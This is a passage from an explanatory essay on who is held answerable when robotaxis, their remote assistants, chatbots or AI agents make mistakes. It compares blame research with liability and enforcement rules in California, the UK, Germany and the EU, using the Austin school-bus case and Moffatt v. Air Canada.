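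Awad and colleagues warn that juries might therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars. Their result is limited, however, because they found no such difference between humans and machines in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. In addition, all the human drivers were inside the car rather than assisting remotely.

In the Austin case, the ratings would depend heavily on how the incident is described. If people think the car was right to stop and a worker was wrong to release it, the closest scenario is the one in which only a human second driver made a mistake, where the human was rated 87 and the machine 16. If they think the car should also have rejected the worker's answer, then both made mistakes, and the machine's rating would probably be much higher. A company that describes remote assistance as mere advice may therefore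 draw attention to its software's role in accepting that advice.

Later research supports the worry about unfair blame, though not uniformly. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* found that people blamed drivers even for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) reviews work by Zhai and colleagues, who found that people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. Participants still held passengers in fully automated cars somewhat responsible, partly because they expected passengers to foresee possible harm.

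Yamazoe and Yamaguchi also asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, about future self-driving ambulances whose crew would not have to touch the steering wheel or pedals. Even so, 21 of the 34 chose the crew on board as most responsible for a crash in normal driving, and 19 did so for emergency driving. Only eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer for normal driving, and nine for emergency driving. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave them about 85% of the responsibility on average.

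A strong sense of professional duty seems a more plausible explanation than a wish to protect the machine's makers, since these respondents were largely assigning responsibility to people like themselves. The survey is small. It didn't describe how the crash happened or whether the crew could have prevented it, so some respondents may have assumed the crew were supposed to be watching the road. One said they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while it was on.

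Experiments on blame for remote operators appear to be rare, and none of the studies above included a remote operator. A useful experiment would keep the mistake the same and change only where the person sat, what they could see and how long they had to respond. If participants blamed a remote worker with four seconds and one camera view as much as a driver behind the wheel, that would be good evidence of a moral crumple zone.

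### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's proposed remedy is "meaningful human control", an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two conditions. Both apply to the whole system, including its people and organisations:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
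- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands what it can and can't do, and also recognises their own responsibility for it and is able to live up to it.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A driverless car on a simple, dedicated lane might meet both without supervision, while a car with a remote worker might fail both. A worker who has four seconds to answer and doesn't know what the car will do with the answer can't satisfy the tracing condition, so somebody else would have to.

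In Austin, the system failed to track an important reason, the safety of children getting on a bus, at least when the car drove off. Whether it met the tracing condition depends on facts that Waymo has not published. If an engineer knew that a single "No" could release a car, understood the danger and had the power to change the rule, that engineer could fairly be held responsible. If no one person had that knowledge, understanding and power, the company had created the kind of gap in responsibility that the condition is meant to prevent.

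One objection is that outsiders can hardly verify either condition. Tracking has to hold in situations that have not happened yet. Suppose a company replays 300 encounters with stopped school buses and the system handles them all correctly. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 500 such buses a day could illegally pass five of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 replays without a failure, and they would have to resemble real traffic.

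Tracing is difficult for a different reason, because it depends on what people know and care about. A company could appear to satisfy it by naming a "responsible engineer" who has never watched a remote worker answer a question. An auditor could test that engineer's knowledge by playing recorded exchanges, stopping each one before the end, and asking what the car did next. An engineer who often guessed wrong would not understand the system well enough. Testing whether the engineer could get a dangerous rule changed would be harder, but the auditor could start by asking about the last time they tried.

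## Whom does the law hold answerable?

Courts and regulators often have to hold somebody answerable before anyone has worked out who made the decision. They can investigate afterwards to find out who was at fault, or the law can name a party in advance to answer regardless of who decided. Parking fines often work the second way, since the registered keeper gets the bill even if somebody else parked the car.

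If a rule names the answerable party in advance, a police officer doesn't have to learn whether a robotaxi's software or a remote worker misjudged a school bus, and an injured pedestrian may not have to either. But somebody still has to check that the rule applies, for instance that the software was driving at the time. The named party may want its money back from whoever made the mistake, and a regulator can't prevent a repeat without knowing what went wrong. The rule therefore mostly postpones attribution and leaves it to people better able to do it.

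### California's notices

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. Since 1 July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer instead. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving put people at risk.

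The notice carries no fine. The department investigates and decides what the company must fix, and it can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit if the company does not make those fixes (The Washington Times, 2026). The company may dispute the violation, and the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe (FindLaw, *California Code, Vehicle Code*).

Even if a remote assistant's wrong answer caused the violation, the manufacturer still receives the notice and has to respond to it. The assistant's mistake may affect what the department tells the company to fix. Similarly, a 2017 Texas law treats the owner of an engaged ADS as the car's operator for purposes of traffic law.

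California's rule fits remote driving less well. The definition in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* covers violations "while the autonomous technology is engaged", so a company could argue that the technology was not engaged while a person was steering. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have avoided this problem by having the manufacturer cited for any violation by an autonomous vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat, even if someone was driving it remotely.

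An officer also has to observe the violation, and it is unclear whether watching a school bus's camera footage afterwards would count.

### The UK's two answerable companies

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* divides responsibility between two roles. An "authorised self-driving entity" has general responsibility for ensuring that a vehicle continues to drive itself safely and legally. If the vehicle can travel without a responsible person on board, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Remote workers would normally work for the operator. These duties do not seem to prevent one company from taking both roles.

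Under the Act, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if its self-driving feature is engaged and it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control. Nobody has to prove what any person knew or intended. The government can then order the self-driving entity to prevent similar infractions, compensate road users or pay a penalty.

However, these sanctions do not apply to the entity if the infraction was "wholly caused" by an operator's breach of its licensing requirements. This exception makes attribution necessary again. Suppose a remote worker wrongly tells a car that there is no school bus ahead, and the car drives past one. The worker's mistake may not be a breach by the operator if the operator trained and supervised its staff as the rules required. Even a breach would not be the whole cause if the software should have rejected the answer or the question was badly worded.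 The entity would therefore remain answerable in most cases where a person and software both contributed. The government can still suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation after an infraction, regardless of who caused it.

Keeping most cases with the entity fits the Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. The department wrote that remote assistance should not be safety-critical and that the ADS should keep final responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The Austin question would be hard to reconcile with that policy, because a wrong answer could let a car drive past children boarding a bus.

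If a remote worker drives the car with its self-driving feature disengaged, the Act does not treat any offence as the vehicle's infraction, and ordinary driving law would presumably apply to the worker. To limit disputes about this, each vehicle's authorisation must specify how the feature is engaged and disengaged. Under the Act, a vehicle does not travel "autonomously" if somebody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention, so a company's cars might not qualify if remote staff watched every one, ready to brake.

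Most of this is not yet in force. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. A separate permit scheme for passenger services began on 15 May 2026, but without its civil sanctions, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology law. To grant these permits in London, the government needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. When the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) appeared in October, no company had launched a fully driverless passenger service in London or elsewhere in Europe.

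### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), has included rules for driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Each vehicle has a "technical supervisor", who must be a person, not a company. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to judge them. The supervisor may approve a manoeuvre only if the data allow them to judge it and it would not endanger traffic.

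This procedure makes the person's part in the decision clearer than it was in Austin, because a German supervisor approves a movement instead of answering a question. A supervisor who approves a dangerous movement without looking has breached a personal legal duty.

An injured person usually does not need to sue the supervisor, because the vehicle's keeper, normally the company running it, is liable for injuries the vehicle causes in operation, even if nobody was at fault. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), explains that the keeper can escape this liability only in cases of force majeure, and technical faults do not normally count. For driverless vehicles, the law caps the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per accident. A claimant who wants more, or who wants to sue the supervisor personally, has to prove fault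 under general law. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the supervisor.

Remote drivers are in a weaker legal position than supervisors. Germany began a five-year trial of remote driving on 1 December 2025, and Bird & Bird's *Germany* explains that a remote driver counts as the vehicle's driver while controlling it. German law presumes that a driver was at fault for an accident unless the driver proves otherwise. A remote driver who steered a car through a manoeuvre would therefore have to prove that they were careful, whereas if a supervisor had approved the same manoeuvre, the claimant would have to prove that the supervisor was careless.

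| | California | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers first | Manufacturer | Self-driving entity, with separate duties for the operator | Keeper |
| A remote assistant's advice is wrong | Notice goes to the manufacturer | Sanctions on the entity, unless the operator's breach was the whole cause | Keeper pays for injuries, and a careless supervisor may also be liable |
| A remote driver makes a mistake | Unclear whether a notice applies | Probably ordinary driving law | Keeper pays for injuries, and the driver is presumed at fault |
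| In force | Since 1 July 2026 | Mostly not, expected in the second half of 2027 | Since 2021, and since December 2025 for remote driving |

The rules also have different purposes. California's notice is about traffic violations and leaves compensation to ordinary lawsuits, although companies must show that they could pay damages, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech notes. The German keeper's liability is about compensation, so it would not apply to a car that passed a school bus without causing injury or damage.

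### Chatbots and agents

No comparable licensing scheme specifies who is answerable for chatbots or AI agents, so courts apply general law. The best-known example is a small claim against Air Canada. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada then refused the discount because its policy did not allow this.

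In the resulting case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, reasoning that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning seems sound. The result would probably have been the same if an employee had typed the wrong answer, so nobody needed to establish whether a person or software had written it. Moffatt did need evidence of the answer, and had kept a screenshot.

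California has put a similar principle into law. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to civil lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not create liability by itself, and defendants can still dispute causation, or argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

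In the invented case of the deleted shop database, AB 316 would bar the agent's maker from arguing in its defense that the agent had acted on its own. The maker could still blame the developer's vague instructions and broad permissions. AB 316 doesn't determine how much of the loss each party should bear, so a court would still need records of what the developer had approved and what the agent did.

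### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Products on the market or in service by then stay under the 1985 rules. A robotaxi that enters service in November 2026 and an identical one that enters service in January 2027 may therefore come under different laws.

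The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it explicitly covers software, including AI systems. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but has more help than before:

- **Disclosure:** once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
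- **Presumptions:** a court also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Disclosure is limited to evidence the company has, so it would not help if nobody had recorded what a remote worker's screen showed.

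For AI agents, the types of damage covered matter as much as the proof. Under the directive, people can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not for the loss of data used professionally. If an agent deletes a family's photographs, the family may have a claim against the agent's maker, but if it deletes a shop's order database, the shop would have to rely on its contract or on other law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to help claimants prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

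### A wrong answer from abroad

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi reaches roadworks where cones separate a strip of road from the traffic. Its software can't tell whether the strip is a temporary footpath, so it sends the question to a remote worker in another country, employed by a contractor. The worker wrongly answers "no". The software accepts this and drives past at 15 miles per hour instead of 5. A woman steps out from behind a skip two metres ahead, and the car hits her and breaks her leg. Her losses come to $100,000. One company operates the car, and another made both the car and its software.

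The claimant's task depends on which kind of liability she relies on:

| Claim | What she must prove | Who holds most of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against the contractor | The worker answered carelessly, and a careful answer would have prevented the injury | The contractor (training, working hours) and the operator (images, times) |
| Negligence, against the operator | It chose or supervised the contractor badly, or gave workers too little time | The operator |
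| Negligence, against the manufacturer | It was careless in letting one answer raise the car's speed | The manufacturer |
| The German keeper's liability | The car's operation injured her | Police, witnesses and doctors |
| The UK insurer's liability | An insured car caused the accident while driving itself | The operator or manufacturer |
| Defective product, under the EU directive | The car was defective, and the defect caused the injury | The manufacturer |

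In a negligence claim, she would have to show that the worker's answer made a difference. A car that takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 4.5 metres to stop from 15 miles per hour, but less than one metre from 5. On these figures, the answer caused the injury if the car would otherwise have passed slowly. The manufacturer might respond that the car would have sped up anyway after a few seconds, and testing that claim would require the manufacturer's records or a replay.

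She also has to choose whom to sue. An employer normally answers for an employee's carelessness at work, so she can sue the contractor rather than the worker. But the contractor is abroad, and she may have to persuade a court at home to hear the case and then collect the money in another country. Suing the operator would be more convenient, but in common-law countries such as the UK and the US, a company usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's negligence, although there are exceptions for duties it can't delegate. Without such an exception, she would have to prove that the operator itself was careless.

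In Germany, she could claim from the vehicle's keeper without learning that a remote worker was involved. In the UK, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay victims if an insured automated vehicle caused the accident while driving itself. The Department for Transport explains that the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In both countries, any dispute about the worker's answer comes after she has been compensated.

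Her claim under the EU directive would be less straightforward, because a worker's mistake is not by itself a defect in a product. She could argue that people are entitled to expect a car not to speed up beside a possible footpath on the basis of one unchecked answer. She could also argue that remote assistance is a "related service", which the directive defines as a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Such a service counts as a component if the manufacturer controls it, for instance by authorising the operator to provide it. The manufacturer would probably object that a person's judgement is not a digital service, and no court has yet decided the point. If she proved a defect, the manufacturer could not reduce what it owed her by blaming the contractor.

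### Dividing the loss afterwards

Suppose the operator pays her the full $100,000, and a court later sets the shares of responsibility at 50% for the manufacturer, 30% for the contractor and 20% for the operator. Courts set these percentages by judging how seriously each party was at fault, not by using a formula like 1/(k + 1). The operator recovers $50,000 from the manufacturer. But the operator's contract with the contractor limits the contractor's liability to $10,000 per accident, so the operator bears $40,000, twice its share.

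The contract can matter more than the percentages of fault a court assigns. An operator with enough bargaining power could make a contractor promise to cover every loss from a wrong answer, even if the operator's own time limits contributed to the mistake.

The division can also affect how much the victim receives. In a California negligence case, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the compensation for pain and suffering. If that compensation was $40,000 and she could not collect from the contractor, she would lose the contractor's 30% share, or $12,000, unless the operator was also liable for the contractor's negligence. This rule gives an operator a financial reason to emphasise the remote worker's mistake.

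Evidence still matters for dividing the loss after the victim has been paid. German law is unusually helpful here because it requires the keeper to store the times at which a supervisor released manoeuvres, along with commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside. People with a claim can request the data they need. In the roadworks case, the stored data should include the worker's "no", but apparently not what was on the worker's screen.

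The UK is considering requiring data for insurance claims to be kept for 39 months, the three-year limit for bringing an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the data. The routine entries the department expects would help establish that the insurer must pay, but would not show that a remote worker had given the car a wrong answer.

### Objections to naming one party

One objection is that if the operator pays for every accident, others may take less care. A contractor, for example, would have little reason to train its workers well. The usual reply is that the operator can recover money from a careless contractor or replace it, but this works only if the operator can show, at a reasonable cost, that the contractor was at fault. An operator wouldn't spend $40,000 on lawyers and engineers to recover $30,000. Good records lower that cost, and a contract could set a fixed charge for each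 confirmed wrong answer so that the parties wouldn't need a court.

Liability without fault can also seem unfair, because a company that took every reasonable precaution still has to pay. Manufacturers may respond by raising prices or delaying cars that would be safer than human drivers. But without such a rule, the injured person often bears the cost of an accident, and a company can spread that cost much more easily. If a fleet pays one $100,000 claim for every two million miles, that adds five cents a mile. This argument is weaker for a small company, which may find insurance expensive, and the Department for Transport does not want its own financial requirements to discourage new entrants.

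Naming one company in advance can also protect the businesses that employ remote workers. If the manufacturer receives every notice, the public may never learn that a contractor gave its staff twelve-hour shifts and ten seconds per question. Regulators can help by setting duties for the people who run remote operations, as well as naming who pays. The UK plans to keep the licensed operator responsible when it contracts out remote work, and is asking what rules should cover workers' hours and conditions. Germany goes further for remote drivers by requiring the vehicle's keeper to employ them directly. Bird & Bird objects that this excludes useful business models, such as a service that drives private cars remotely for their owners. That is a drawback, but the rule prevents a keeper from blaming an outside contractor for a remote driver's training or working hours.

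Workers may also benefit when the law holds a company answerable, because a victim who can claim from the company has less reason to pursue them. This protection is mostly financial, and it wouldn't stop an employer from dismissing a worker over one wrong answer, or a prosecutor from charging an individual, as happened to the safety operator in Tempe.
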